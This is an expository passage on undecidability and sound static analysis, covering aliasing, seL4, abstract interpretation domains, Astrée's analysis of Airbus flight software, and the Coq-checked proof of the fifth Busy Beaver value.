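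Aliasing is an exception. Two pointers are aliases if they point to the same memory. Analyzers need to know about aliases because writing through one pointer changes what the program reads through the other. William Landi proved in 1992 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether two pointers are aliases on at least one path. His result applies to languages with if statements, loops, memory allocated at run time, and recursive data structures such as linked lists. G. Ramalingam gave simpler proofs in *The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994).

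Post's correspondence problem helps to explain why. It concerns a finite set of tiles, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The question is whether one can lay tiles in a row, using each as often as one likes, so that the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same text. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no procedure can answer this for every set of tiles. For any set, we can write the following program:

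```
make a new cell and point both a and b to it
repeat one or more times:
    choose any tile
    add its top word to the front of list a
    add its bottom word to the front of list b
repeat any number of times:
    choose any letter
    from a and from b, follow the link for that letter
```

Each letter in a list is a link from one cell to the next, and a missing link leads to no cell. The two lists share only their last cell. In the second loop, a and b can both reach this cell only if the lists spell the same text, so they can be aliases at the end if and only if the tiles have a solution. The program tests no conditions, so assuming that every path can run does not make the question easier.

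Whether two pointers are aliases on some path is semi-decidable, because a search through the paths will eventually find such a path if one exists. Whether they are aliases on every path is not even semi-decidable.

Reps obtained a similar result in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* for analyses that trace data through a program while matching each function's return to the call that started it. Practical analyzers approximate the answers to such questions. A sound one reports every pair of pointers that may be aliases, and some that never are.

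### Letting a person supply the proof

People can still prove that a particular program is correct despite Rice's theorem. A well-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code always follows a more abstract description of the kernel's behavior, which implies that the code never crashes. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof).

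The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. It was about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C covered. The whole project, including design and implementation, took about 25 person-years, of which about twelve went into proving the kernel itself. The group later extended the proof to the compiled program.

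The work continues after the first proof, because a change to the program can invalidate it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's design and requirements changed. Cousot (2020), in *Is Static Analysis Successful?*, cites the security software of a driverless metro line in Paris as an industrial success for proofs of this kind, but describes the method as slow and dependent on specialists.

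A proof shows only that the program matches its description, which may itself be wrong. Even so, such proofs seem to prevent many errors in practice. The seL4 project cites a study that ran C compilers on randomly generated programs to look for cases where they produced wrong code. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof of correctness, as seL4 does. As of early 2011, the researchers had found such errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in the development version of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

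### Finding a proof and checking one

In the seL4 project, people found the proof and a computer checked it. Cousot and colleagues show that these two tasks differ in principle. In their terms, an analyser takes a program and must produce a true assertion about it, such as "the output is never above 100". A verifier takes a program and a proposed assertion, and answers "true" or "don't know". Both must always stop. By these definitions, the eBPF verifier acts largely as an analyser, because it works out the ranges itself.

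Any analyser can serve as a verifier. If it finds that a program's output is between 0 and 50, it has also confirmed that the output is never above 100. If there are only finitely many possible assertions, a verifier can also serve as an analyser by trying them all and returning the strongest one it confirms. This works only if the verifier confirms at least one assertion for every program and also confirms whatever follows from the assertions it has confirmed.

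With infinitely many assertions, a verifier may have no equally powerful analyser. For example, the assertions could be "stops on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, plus an empty assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these exactly by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the smallest correct n for a program that stops and the empty assertion for one that does not. This would solve the halting problem, so no such analyser exists.

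Cousot and colleagues state this result for every infinite set of assertions, but their proof constructs only one such set, and the general claim is false. A counterexample is the set of assertions "the program's text has at most n characters" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the verifier confirms at least one of these for every program, trying them in order will eventually find one it confirms. In the halting example, the same search might never end, because the empty assertion may be the only true one.

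Letting one program find a proof and another check it can also reduce the eBPF verifier's false alarms. When the verifier cannot show that an operation is safe, an extension called the eBPF Certificate Framework generates the condition under which it would be unsafe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that this condition can never hold, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps, and the key steps show that u + (800 − u) = 800. Cai and colleagues report that extensions of this kind have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

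Here the kernel does not have to trust the solver, but it does have to trust the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. It accepted some kinds of proof step without checking their conclusions, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. Keel's guarantee still depends on unverified code, including the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the condition and the compiler that translates Keel into machine code.

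## Building an analyzer that misses no errors

The eBPF verifier's ranges are a simple form of abstract interpretation, a general method for building sound analyzers. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the method as a unified approach to program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. Researchers have since applied it to Turing machines and neural networks.

An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. A description may include values that never occur, but it must include every value that does. If no value in the descriptions causes an error, no run of the program can produce one.

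### Analyzing a loop

The designer of such an analyzer first chooses an abstract domain, the set of descriptions the analyzer can use. In the interval domain, a description gives the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. For a whole number x, [0, 5] means x is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The designer then defines what each kind of statement does to a description. Adding 1 turns [0, 5] into [1, 6]. The test x < 3 splits [0, 5] into [0, 2] where it succeeds and [3, 5] where it fails. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], since the smallest difference is the lowest first number minus the highest second number. Where two paths meet, the analyzer merges their ranges into the smallest range that contains both, so [0, 1] and [5, 6] become [0, 6]. The merged range includes 2, 3 and 4, which neither path can produce.

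For a program without loops, one pass through these rules is enough. A loop is harder because the number of rounds may be unknown or unlimited. Take this one:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
```

The analyzer needs a range that contains the value of x every time the program reaches the loop test. It starts with [0, 0]. After one round x can also be 1, so the range becomes [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. The analyzer can stop when another round adds no new values, and the range is then called a fixed point. Reaching it takes a hundred rounds here. It would take a billion rounds for a loop that counts to a billion, and the analyzer would never finish on a loop that counts without limit.

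Widening forces the search to stop. The analyzer compares two successive ranges, and if an end has changed, it moves that end to infinity. From [0, 0] to [0, 1] only the upper end has changed, so the range becomes [0, ∞). Each end can move to infinity only once, so the range soon stops growing. The analyzer confirms this by running one more round. The loop test reduces [0, ∞) to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and merging this with the starting value gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞).

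The range [0, ∞) is correct but much too wide, and the extra round already gives a better one. Whenever the program reaches the test, x is either its starting value, 0, or the result of a round that began with x in [0, ∞). Any such round ends with x in [1, 100], so the range at the test is [0, 100]. Replacing a range with a smaller one in this way is called narrowing. The program leaves the loop only when x < 100 is false, so the analyzer has established that x is exactly 100 at the end.

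Finally, the analyzer checks each operation that could go wrong. Suppose an array has elements numbered 0 to 99. If the loop reads element x before adding 1, x lies in [0, 99] and the analyzer raises no alarm. If the program reads element x after the loop, the analyzer raises an alarm, and in this case the error is real.

### Why no error slips through

The range [0, 100] is sound however the analyzer arrived at it. It contains the starting value, and if x is in the range before a round, x is still in the range after it. By induction, x is in the range after any number of rounds. Widening can therefore make arbitrarily crude guesses, because the analyzer accepts a guess only after checking that another round adds no new values.

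For everything else, the description after a statement must include every value the statement can produce from the values described before it. If every kind of statement meets this condition, so does every program built from such statements. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) therefore describes abstract interpretation as sound by construction.

A mistake in a single rule can destroy the guarantee, as the eBPF verifier's flaw with outdated ranges did. Computer arithmetic makes such mistakes easy because it does not follow the ordinary laws of numbers. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the web page of an analyzer for C programs, describes a program that adds 10²¹ to a number near 10³⁸, subtracts 10²¹ from the same number, and prints the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2 × 10²¹, but the program prints 0 because rounding removes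 both changes. A sound analyzer must describe what the machine computes, so it rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up.

### A false alarm and its removal

Suppose that x is an input between 0 and 100, and consider this program:

```
y = x
z = x - y
result = 10 / (z + 1)
```

Since y equals x, z is always 0 and the program always divides by 1. The interval domain records only that x and y each lie in [0, 100]. The subtraction rule gives [−100, 100] for z, so z + 1 lies in [−99, 101]. This range contains 0, so the analyzer reports a possible division by zero. The eBPF verifier rejected the program with the 800-byte buffer for the same reason.

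A relational domain records how variables relate to each other. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* introduced one that records constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are any two variables and c is a number. The name comes from the shape that these constraints describe for two variables, which has at most eight sides. After y = x, the octagon domain records x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0. The analyzer then finds that x − y is 0, so z is 0, z + 1 is 1, and the alarm disappears.

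Octagons also help when a limit is unknown. Miné's example is a program that simulates random walks of m steps and counts how many end at each position, in an array indexed from −m to m. Because m is a parameter, no fixed number bounds the position a. The octagon domain can still express a − m ≤ 0 and −a − m ≤ 0, which prove that the program never writes outside the array.

The analyzer stores these constraints in a matrix with two rows and two columns for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negative. It also has to derive implied constraints. For example, x − y ≤ 3 and y − w ≤ 4 imply x − w ≤ 7. Finding the tightest constraint for every pair is like finding the shortest route between every pair of towns, and takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables.

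| Domain | What it records | Cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lowest and highest value of each variable | Proportional to n |
| Octagons | Also the limits on the sum and difference of each pair | Memory proportional to n², time to n³ |
| Polyhedra | Any linear inequality, such as 2x + 3y − w ≤ 7 | Exponential in n, in practice |

For a program with 10,000 variables, the octagon matrix has 400 million entries, and the analyzer would need a new version of it for each part of the program. Analyzers therefore usually divide the variables into small groups, called packs, and use a separate octagon for each. *Sparsity Preserving Algorithms for Octagons* (2016) explains why octagons take so much computation even when most variables are unrelated. Once the analyzer has a range for every variable, the usual algorithms use those ranges to derive a constraint for every pair, and the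 matrix fills up with entries that add no information.

Octagons cannot express that x = 2y, so a program that sets x to 2y and divides by x − 2y + 1 can still cause a false alarm. Polyhedra can express this equation, but not x = y². The extended version of Rice's theorem implies that every sound analyzer that always stops will raise some false alarms, however rich its domain.

### Precision lost in widening

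An analyzer can also miss a range that its domain is able to express. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, discusses a counter that returns to 0 when it passes 42. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
i = 0
repeat forever:
    if a signal arrives:
        i = i + 1
        if i > 42: i = 0
```

The counter i always stays in [0, 42], and this range is a fixed point. But the analyzer starts with [0, 0], and when the upper end grows to 1, it widens the range to [0, ∞). Narrowing does not help, because i keeps its value if no signal arrives, so another round that starts with [0, ∞) also ends with [0, ∞).

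Now suppose that i can start anywhere from 0 to 42. The first round adds no new values, so the analyzer finds [0, 42] without widening. It gets a better result despite having less information about the starting value. Monniaux warns that such behaviour may surprise users. In another of his examples, adding a variable that only counts rounds makes a polyhedron analysis lose the upper limit of a different variable, which the counter does not affect.

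One remedy is to widen in stages. The designer chooses a list of thresholds, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and widening moves an end of the range to the next threshold instead of straight to infinity. For the counter, the range grows to [0, 1], then [0, 10], then [0, 100]. Another round leaves [0, 100] unchanged, so the analyzer has established that i never exceeds 100. That is less precise than a bound of 42 but enough to rule out an overflow.

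Thresholds also work for a common pattern in control software, in which a program repeatedly replaces x with 0.9x + 35. If x starts at 0, it rises towards 350 and never passes it. Ordinary widening gives [0, ∞), which narrowing cannot reduce. With thresholds, the analyzer first tries 100 as the upper end, but one round can take x from 100 to 125. It then tries 1,000, and one round from there gives at most 935, so the range [0, 1000] is stable. Narrowing can then lower the upper end to 935, 876.5 and so on. Every range in this sequence is sound, so the analyzer can stop at any point.

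For some programs, an algorithm can find the best range directly. If the counter's range is [0, h], then h must equal the larger of h and min(42, h + 1). Every h from 42 upwards satisfies this equation, and a solver can find the smallest, 42. Other domains need no widening, such as the linear equations in Karr's algorithm. Whenever the algorithm has to drop an equation, the set of solutions gains at least one dimension, which can happen at most n times with n variables.

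### Domains that lose nothing

Abstract interpretation is complete for a program when it gives the same description as running the program on all the actual values and then describing the results. Monniaux's example is casting out nines, a method once taught in schools for checking multiplication, which replaces every number with its remainder after division by 9. To check that 123 × 456 = 56,088, one multiplies the remainders of 123 and 456, which are both 6, to get 36, whose remainder is 0. The remainder of 56,088 is also 0. For addition and multiplication, calculating with remainders always gives the remainder of the true result.

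Intervals are complete for some calculations but not others. If x lies in [0, 100], the range [5, 105] for x + 5 is exact. In the earlier example, the best range for z is [0, 0], but the analyzer computed [−100, 100].

The result can also depend on how the programmer writes an expression. If x lies in [0, 1], the interval rules give [−0.2, 1] for x − 0.2x and [0, 0.8] for 0.8x, although the two are equal in exact arithmetic. So rewriting a program can remove a false alarm without changing what the program does.

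Completeness prevents false alarms only for errors that the domain can describe well enough. If x is either 0 or 10, the smallest interval containing both values is [0, 10]. Even a complete interval analyzer therefore reports a possible division by zero for 1/(x − 5), although x − 5 is always −5 or 5.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi studied a weaker condition, local completeness, which requires only that the analysis lose no precision for one given set of inputs. They showed that no procedure can list all the programs that meet this condition for a given domain, unless the domain keeps all information or none. Under mild assumptions, no procedure can list all the programs that fail the condition either. So no general method can confirm every case in which a domain suits a program, or every case in which it does not.

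Carpenter and Giacobazzi also proved that there is a decidable set of programs that contains, for every locally complete program, at least one program that computes the same function. A language could therefore in principle accept only programs from this set and still express every function that locally complete programs compute. The result is far from a usable language, and they describe their contribution as primarily theoretical. Their method for building the set relies on transformations that may change what a program computes, so it cannot be used to repair a given program automatically.

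For some narrow questions, designers have built analyses that are both exact and practical. Monniaux describes one for processor caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. When a certain kind of cache is full, it discards the block of data that the program used least recently. If such a cache has room for four blocks, a block stays in it until the program has used four others. To tell whether a block is still in the cache, the analyzer therefore needs to track only which other blocks the program has used since it last used that one, not their order or contents.

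This analysis is exact if every path through the code can run. That assumption works well here, though it simplified the aliasing problem less than one might hope. An exact analysis has only one correct answer, so Monniaux and his colleagues could test their implementation against a slower one, and the comparison revealed a subtle bug.

### Analysis as proof

An abstract interpretation can also be written as a formal proof. Hoare logic, a standard system for proving programs correct, uses statements of the form "if P is true before this code runs, Q is true afterwards". In ordinary Hoare logic, a person has to find a condition, such as a variable's range, that holds in every round of a loop. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system called APPL, whose statements use descriptions from an abstract domain and whose rules include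 widening and narrowing. Every run of an analyzer that uses this domain, widening and narrowing corresponds to a proof, which a small separate program could in principle check, much as Keel checks proofs for the eBPF verifier.

The hard part was reasoning by cases, which is valid in ordinary Hoare logic but can fail with abstract descriptions. Suppose a domain can describe an integer as negative, positive or unknown, but not as "anything except 0". If x is negative, x² is positive, and the same holds if x is positive. The domain's closest description of "negative or positive" is "unknown", so combining the two cases would give the conclusion that x² is positive for every x, which is false for 0.

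APPL allows the step only if combining the descriptions adds nothing that the separate cases leave out. With this restriction, the system is provably sound. It is also provably complete in a relative sense, meaning that every true statement has a proof if the available descriptions are expressive enough. Completeness does not require widening or narrowing, which add no provable statements but let a machine find proofs in finitely many steps.

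Reasoning by cases can give more precise results than the usual analysis with the same domain. Baldan, Bruni and colleagues use a loop in which x rises from −4 to 5 and the program sets z to x · x in each round. The interval rule for multiplication treats the two factors as unrelated, so it allows −4 · 4 and gives [−16, 16] for z. Analyzing negative and non-negative values of x separately gives [1, 16] and [0, 16], which combine to [0, 16] and exclude negative values of z.

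### Astrée and the Airbus programs

Astrée is the best-known demonstration that a sound analyzer can raise very few false alarms on a large program. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started work on it in November 2001. Astrée looks for run-time errors in C code, such as division by zero, access outside an array and arithmetic overflow. An overflow led to the destruction of the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

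Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem for large programs. If a program contains 100,000 operations that could go wrong and the analyzer raises a false alarm for 1% of them, someone has to examine 1,000 alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) estimates that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of work.

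Their main test program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables, and the analyzer they started with raised 1,200 false alarms on it. To improve the analyzer, they used a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat almost any alarm as false. They traced sample alarms back through the code to the point where the analysis had lost precision, then made a rule more exact, adjusted the widening, or added a domain. One cause often led to dozens or hundreds of alarms, so a single change could remove them all. In the end, 11 alarms remained on the main program, and 3 on some versions of it.

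One added domain handles counters. An interval analyzer reports that a counter of outside events may overflow, because nothing in the code limits it. But such a counter grows by at most one per cycle of the program's main loop, and the system runs for a limited time. If the loop runs 100 times a second for at most 100 hours, the counter reaches at most 36 million, far below the 32-bit integer maximum of about 2.1 billion. Astrée therefore relates each counter to a hidden clock.

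Another domain deals with digital filters, which smooth signals from sensors. A typical filter computes its next value as 1.5X − 0.7Y + t, where X is the current value, Y is the one before, and t is a new input. Suppose t lies between −1 and 1 and the filter starts at 0. The interval rules allow X to be large and positive while Y is large and negative, so their limit grows in every round and soon reaches infinity. X and Y cannot actually move apart like this. Blanchet and colleagues proved that if X² − aXY + bY² is at most k, it stays at most k in the next round, provided a and b meet certain conditions and k is large enough. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, k can be about 37.5, which keeps X between roughly −14 and 14, ignoring rounding errors. The inequality describes an ellipse, which neither intervals nor octagons can represent.

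Using octagons on all the variables together would have taken too much time and memory, so Astrée used them on small groups of variables called packs. It automatically formed 2,600 packs, averaging four variables each, by grouping variables that appeared together in simple assignments and tests. Only 400 packs improved the result, and using just these reduced the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. Dropping a pack can cause false alarms but never missed errors, so engineers could run the full analysis at night to find the useful packs and use only those the next day.

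| Program | Lines of C | Running time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test program, original analyzer | 132,000 | not reported | 1,200 |
| The same program, refined analyzer (2003) | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min, or 40 min with fewer octagons | 11, or 3 on some versions |
| Airbus A340 flight control (November 2003) | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| Airbus A380 flight control | about 1,000,000 | 14 h | 0 |

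The A340 figures come from the École Normale Supérieure. For the A380, the analysis's running time and lack of false alarms come from the IEEE Control Systems Society, and the program's length comes from Cousot (2007). None of these sources is independent of the people who built or promoted Astrée. However, Souyris and Delmas, Airbus engineers who worked with the tool, confirm in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that it raises few false alarms on programs of the kind it was made for. They add that, for safety and industrial reasons, engineers must still fine-tune the analysis to eliminate the rest.

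### Why a restricted style of C helped

These programs use only a small part of the C language. They never request new memory while running, so the analyzer can list every variable in advance. They contain no recursion (no function calls itself, directly or through others), so Astrée can analyze each call separately, as if the function's code appeared at that place. They use pointers only to pass variables to functions, which avoids most of the aliasing problem.

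These programs also have a simple structure. Each repeats one loop that reads the sensors, computes new values, sends them out and waits for the next clock tick. Engineers specify much of the calculation as diagrams, which another program translates into C. The same patterns therefore recur throughout the code, and a domain that handles one digital filter handles all filters of that type.

When a program is hard to analyze, Astrée raises an alarm and continues, whereas the eBPF verifier rejects the program. But Astrée's designers could concentrate on a narrow family of programs because the makers of flight-control software had already accepted strict rules for other reasons. Delmas and Souyris describe a tuning process in which the designers first specialize the tool for a family of programs and the users then adjust it to each one, which requires close cooperation.

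The proof also depends on users to specify the possible ranges of some inputs and the longest time the system can run. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof does not cover what happens next. Astrée checks only for run-time errors and violations of conditions that users write into the code, so a flight-control program could pass and still move the wrong control surface.

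*AstréeA*, a paper on a successor to Astrée for programs that run several tasks at once, argues that Astrée disproved the view that sound analyzers are too imprecise to be useful on large programs. This holds for the programs Astrée's designers tuned it for, but AstréeA's results show how much the style of the code matters. According to *INS*, a document from the French research funding agency ANR, AstréeA could analyze an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines after four years of work, but it still raised many alarms. Its developers planned to refine it step by step, as they had refined Astrée, until it raised none.

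The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. The research version did not support recursion or programs that request memory while running. *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, a page from the distributor INDES, describes a version that handles both and also checks for errors between tasks running at the same time. This is a seller's description of which programs the tool accepts, and the zero-false-alarm results in the table come from flight-control code written in the restricted style.

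## Combining partial deciders, from Turing machines to verification competitions

Astrée's designers concentrated on one family of programs. To cover a wider range, one can run several tools in turn, giving each the cases that earlier tools left open. Such tools are partial deciders, which always stop and may answer "unknown" but never give a wrong yes or no. The combination answers "unknown" only when every tool does, but this must still happen for infinitely many programs. For one class of very small programs, however, researchers kept adding methods until they had decided every program in it.

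### The Busy Beaver problem

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape divided into cells. At each step, its current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. With two symbols, 0 and 1, a five-state machine is a table of ten entries. The machine stops when it reaches an entry with no instruction.

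In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run before it stops if it starts on a tape of 0s. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. There are only finitely many n-state machines, so S(n) is a definite number for every n.

A method that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. Given a program M and an input w, we could build a Turing machine that writes w on the blank tape and then runs M. If this machine had n states, we would compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. Any computable upper bound on S(n) would also work, so S(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

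Researchers can still find some individual values of S. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6 and S(3) is 21. In 1963 Radó called the case of four states "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that S(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this to be the longest run. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870.

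### From 16 trillion machines to 181 million

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, each either empty or one of 20 instructions, since there are two symbols to write, two directions and five next states. That makes 21¹⁰ tables, or 16,679,880,978,201. Most of them differ only in instructions that the machine never uses. For example, a machine whose first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state moves along the blank tape forever and never uses the other nine entries. So none of the 21⁹ machines that begin this way, about 794 billion, ever halts.

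The proof therefore starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when a machine reaches it, creating and running a new machine for each way of filling that entry. If a machine runs forever, its remaining entries are never used, so they stay empty. The procedure also skips most machines that are copies of others with the states renamed or left and right swapped.

This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 stop and 133,005,895 run forever. The exact total was certain only once the proof was finished, because whether the procedure continues from a machine depends on whether that machine stops.

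### Recognising repetition

The researchers passed each machine through a series of programs that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". The stages in the table are approximate because the proof runs some methods several times with different settings.

| Method | Machines settled | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly and looking for loops | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
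| Tracking the symbols near the head | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Tracking repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Checking a finite automaton found in advance | 23 | under 0.0001% |
| Checking a weighted automaton found in advance | 17 | under 0.0001% |
| Reducing the machine to one already settled | 24 | under 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | under 0.0001% |

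The loop detector runs a machine for a limited number of steps. If the machine stops, the answer is "halts". With a limit of 130 steps, it decided 175,318,263 machines. Some of the machines that run forever return to an earlier configuration, with the same tape, state and position of the head, where the machine reads and writes. Far more of them repeat a pattern that moves along the tape, so no configuration recurs.

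*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such moving patterns. It compares two moments when the head reaches a cell farther to the right than ever before. Suppose the machine is in the same state both times, and the symbols behind the head match as far back as the head went between the two moments. Since everything ahead is still 0, the machine will repeat the same steps forever, each time farther to the right.

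The same work includes a method that traces a machine's steps backwards from the point where it would stop. One machine shows no obvious pattern in its first 10,000 steps, but tracing back three steps from its only stopping point leads to a contradiction. The machine therefore cannot stop after more than three steps, and since it has already run for 10,000, it never stops. The final proof did not need this method, but the example shows that a machine with complicated behaviour can have a very short proof that it never stops.

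### Closed sets of configurations

The methods that settled most of the remaining machines use abstract interpretation to find a set of configurations that contains the start, contains the next configuration after each of its members, and contains no halting configuration. A machine that starts inside such a set never leaves it, so it never halts. Researchers on the problem call this the Closed Tape Language method.

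Consider this three-state machine, which starts in state A:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | no instruction | write 1, move left, go to A |

The machine builds a block of 1s, moving back and forth across it and adding a 1 at each end. Every crossing takes longer than the one before, so the loop detector finds no repetition. The machine would stop only if it read a 0 in state C. The following configurations form a closed set, where "the block" is an unbroken row of 1s on a tape that otherwise contains only 0s:

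- state A on a blank tape;
- state B on any 1 in the block, or on the first 0 to its right;
- state C on any 1 in the block;
- state A on any 1 in the block, or on the first 0 to its left.

The starting configuration is in the set. From there the machine writes a 1, moves right and enters state B, with its head on the first 0 to the right of a block containing a single 1. In state B it moves right until it reads a 0, replaces it with a 1 and steps back onto the block in state C. From state C it moves left into state A, either onto another 1 or onto the first 0 to the left of the block. In state A it moves left until it reads a 0, replaces it with a 1 and steps back onto the block in state B. Every step therefore leads to another member of the set, and in no member is the machine in state C reading a 0.

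The set is larger than it needs to be. It includes configurations with state C in the middle of a long block, but C always occurs one cell from the right end. The extra configurations don't affect the result here because none of them is a halting configuration. If one were, the method would give no answer.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Closed Tape Language* describes how a program can build such a set automatically. The program begins with the starting configuration and adds whatever can follow, until nothing new appears or it reaches a stopping point. Because there are infinitely many configurations, it groups them into classes.

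The most productive version records only the state, the symbol under the head and the n nearest symbols on each side. When the head moves, the description needs a new symbol at the edge, and the program tries every symbol that fits what it has already seen on that side. There are finitely many such descriptions, so the search ends. On the example machine, n = 1 is enough. The machine always enters state B by writing a 1 and moving right, so in state B there is always a 1 to the left of the head. It enters state C only by moving left from B, so in state C it always reads that 1.

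This method settled 99.89% of the non-halting machines that the loop detector had missed. About 5.1 million of them needed only the basic version. For nearly 900,000 more, the program had to record with each cell the states in which the machine had visited it and the symbols it had read there.

Another method looks for repeating blocks of symbols. Once a block occurs, say, three times in a row, the method treats it as occurring three or more times, much as widening replaces a growing limit with infinity. Blanchard and colleagues searched for suitable block lengths in advance and stored the ones that worked for each of the 6,577 machines.

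For 40 machines, the proof contains a precomputed certificate and only checks it, because finding one could take weeks of computation. Of these certificates, 23 are finite automata, which read a row of symbols and accept or reject it. A finite automaton cannot tell whether a row of 0s is followed by equally many 1s, because it cannot count without limit. The other 17 are weighted automata, which keep a running total and so can compare two counts. Like a relational domain, they can describe how quantities on the tape depend on each other.

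BusyBeaverWiki's *Irregular Turing Machine* calls a machine irregular if it runs forever but has no closed set that a finite automaton can describe. Most existing deciders cannot settle such machines. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the 17 machines with weighted certificates are irregular, but have not proved it.

### Thirteen individual proofs and the role of Coq

The general methods all failed on thirteen machines. Five of these machines keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relationship and would stop if that relationship ever changed. Another five run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape, and would stop if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment.

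Skelet #1 eventually repeats itself, so the loop detector could decide it in principle. But the repetition begins only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each round takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Contributors found this with a simulator that skips many steps at once. Skelet #10 counts at both ends of the tape using sums of Fibonacci numbers. The last machine to be decided was Skelet #17, whose proof is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

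Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant like Isabelle and Lean. Earlier attempts show why one was needed. For his proof about four-state machines, Brady examined the last machines on long printouts and reported that he was satisfied none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines open, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented, so others could hardly check the claim.

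Tristan Stérin opened the problem to online volunteers in 2022. At first, an independent contributor had to reproduce every program's results, and someone had to write out a proof that its method was correct. In 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a proof that builds the list of machines, runs the deciders, and shows that each decider's answers are correct, all inside Coq. The complete check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

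A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the theorem's statement and definitions, which are in a 121-line file. This matters because a single wrong answer from a decider could have invalidated the result, since a machine wrongly reported to run forever might have been the one that runs longest before halting.

### Six states and beyond

The same approach has not yielded S(6). BusyBeaverWiki lists 608 six-state machines that remain undecided, counting equivalent ones once.

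| States | Machines after the reduction | Individual proofs | Undecided machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 858,909 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 181,385,789 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | about 33 billion | about 2,000 by 2025 | 608, or 1,303 with equivalent ones |

The undecided machines are about 0.000004% of the total, but S(6) remains unknown because any of them might run longer than every machine examined so far before halting. The record number of steps is already too large to write in ordinary notation, so nobody can find a longer run by simulating every step.

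Whether one undecided machine, Antihydra, stops depends on an open problem in arithmetic. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 8, where an even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

If odd and even numbers occurred like coin tosses, the chance of this ever happening would be about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, so almost everyone expects the machine to run forever. But the sequence is not random, and nobody has a proof. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which asks whether a similar rule always leads to 1 and has been unsolved for decades. About a dozen other six-state machines pose problems that Blanchard and colleagues consider similarly hard. In the tradition of Radó and Brady,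 they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

Larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states checks every even number above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. Another, with 744 states, runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

A machine with 748 states searches through every proof in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. ZF cannot prove the value of S(748) either, since following the machine for that many steps would then prove that it never stops.

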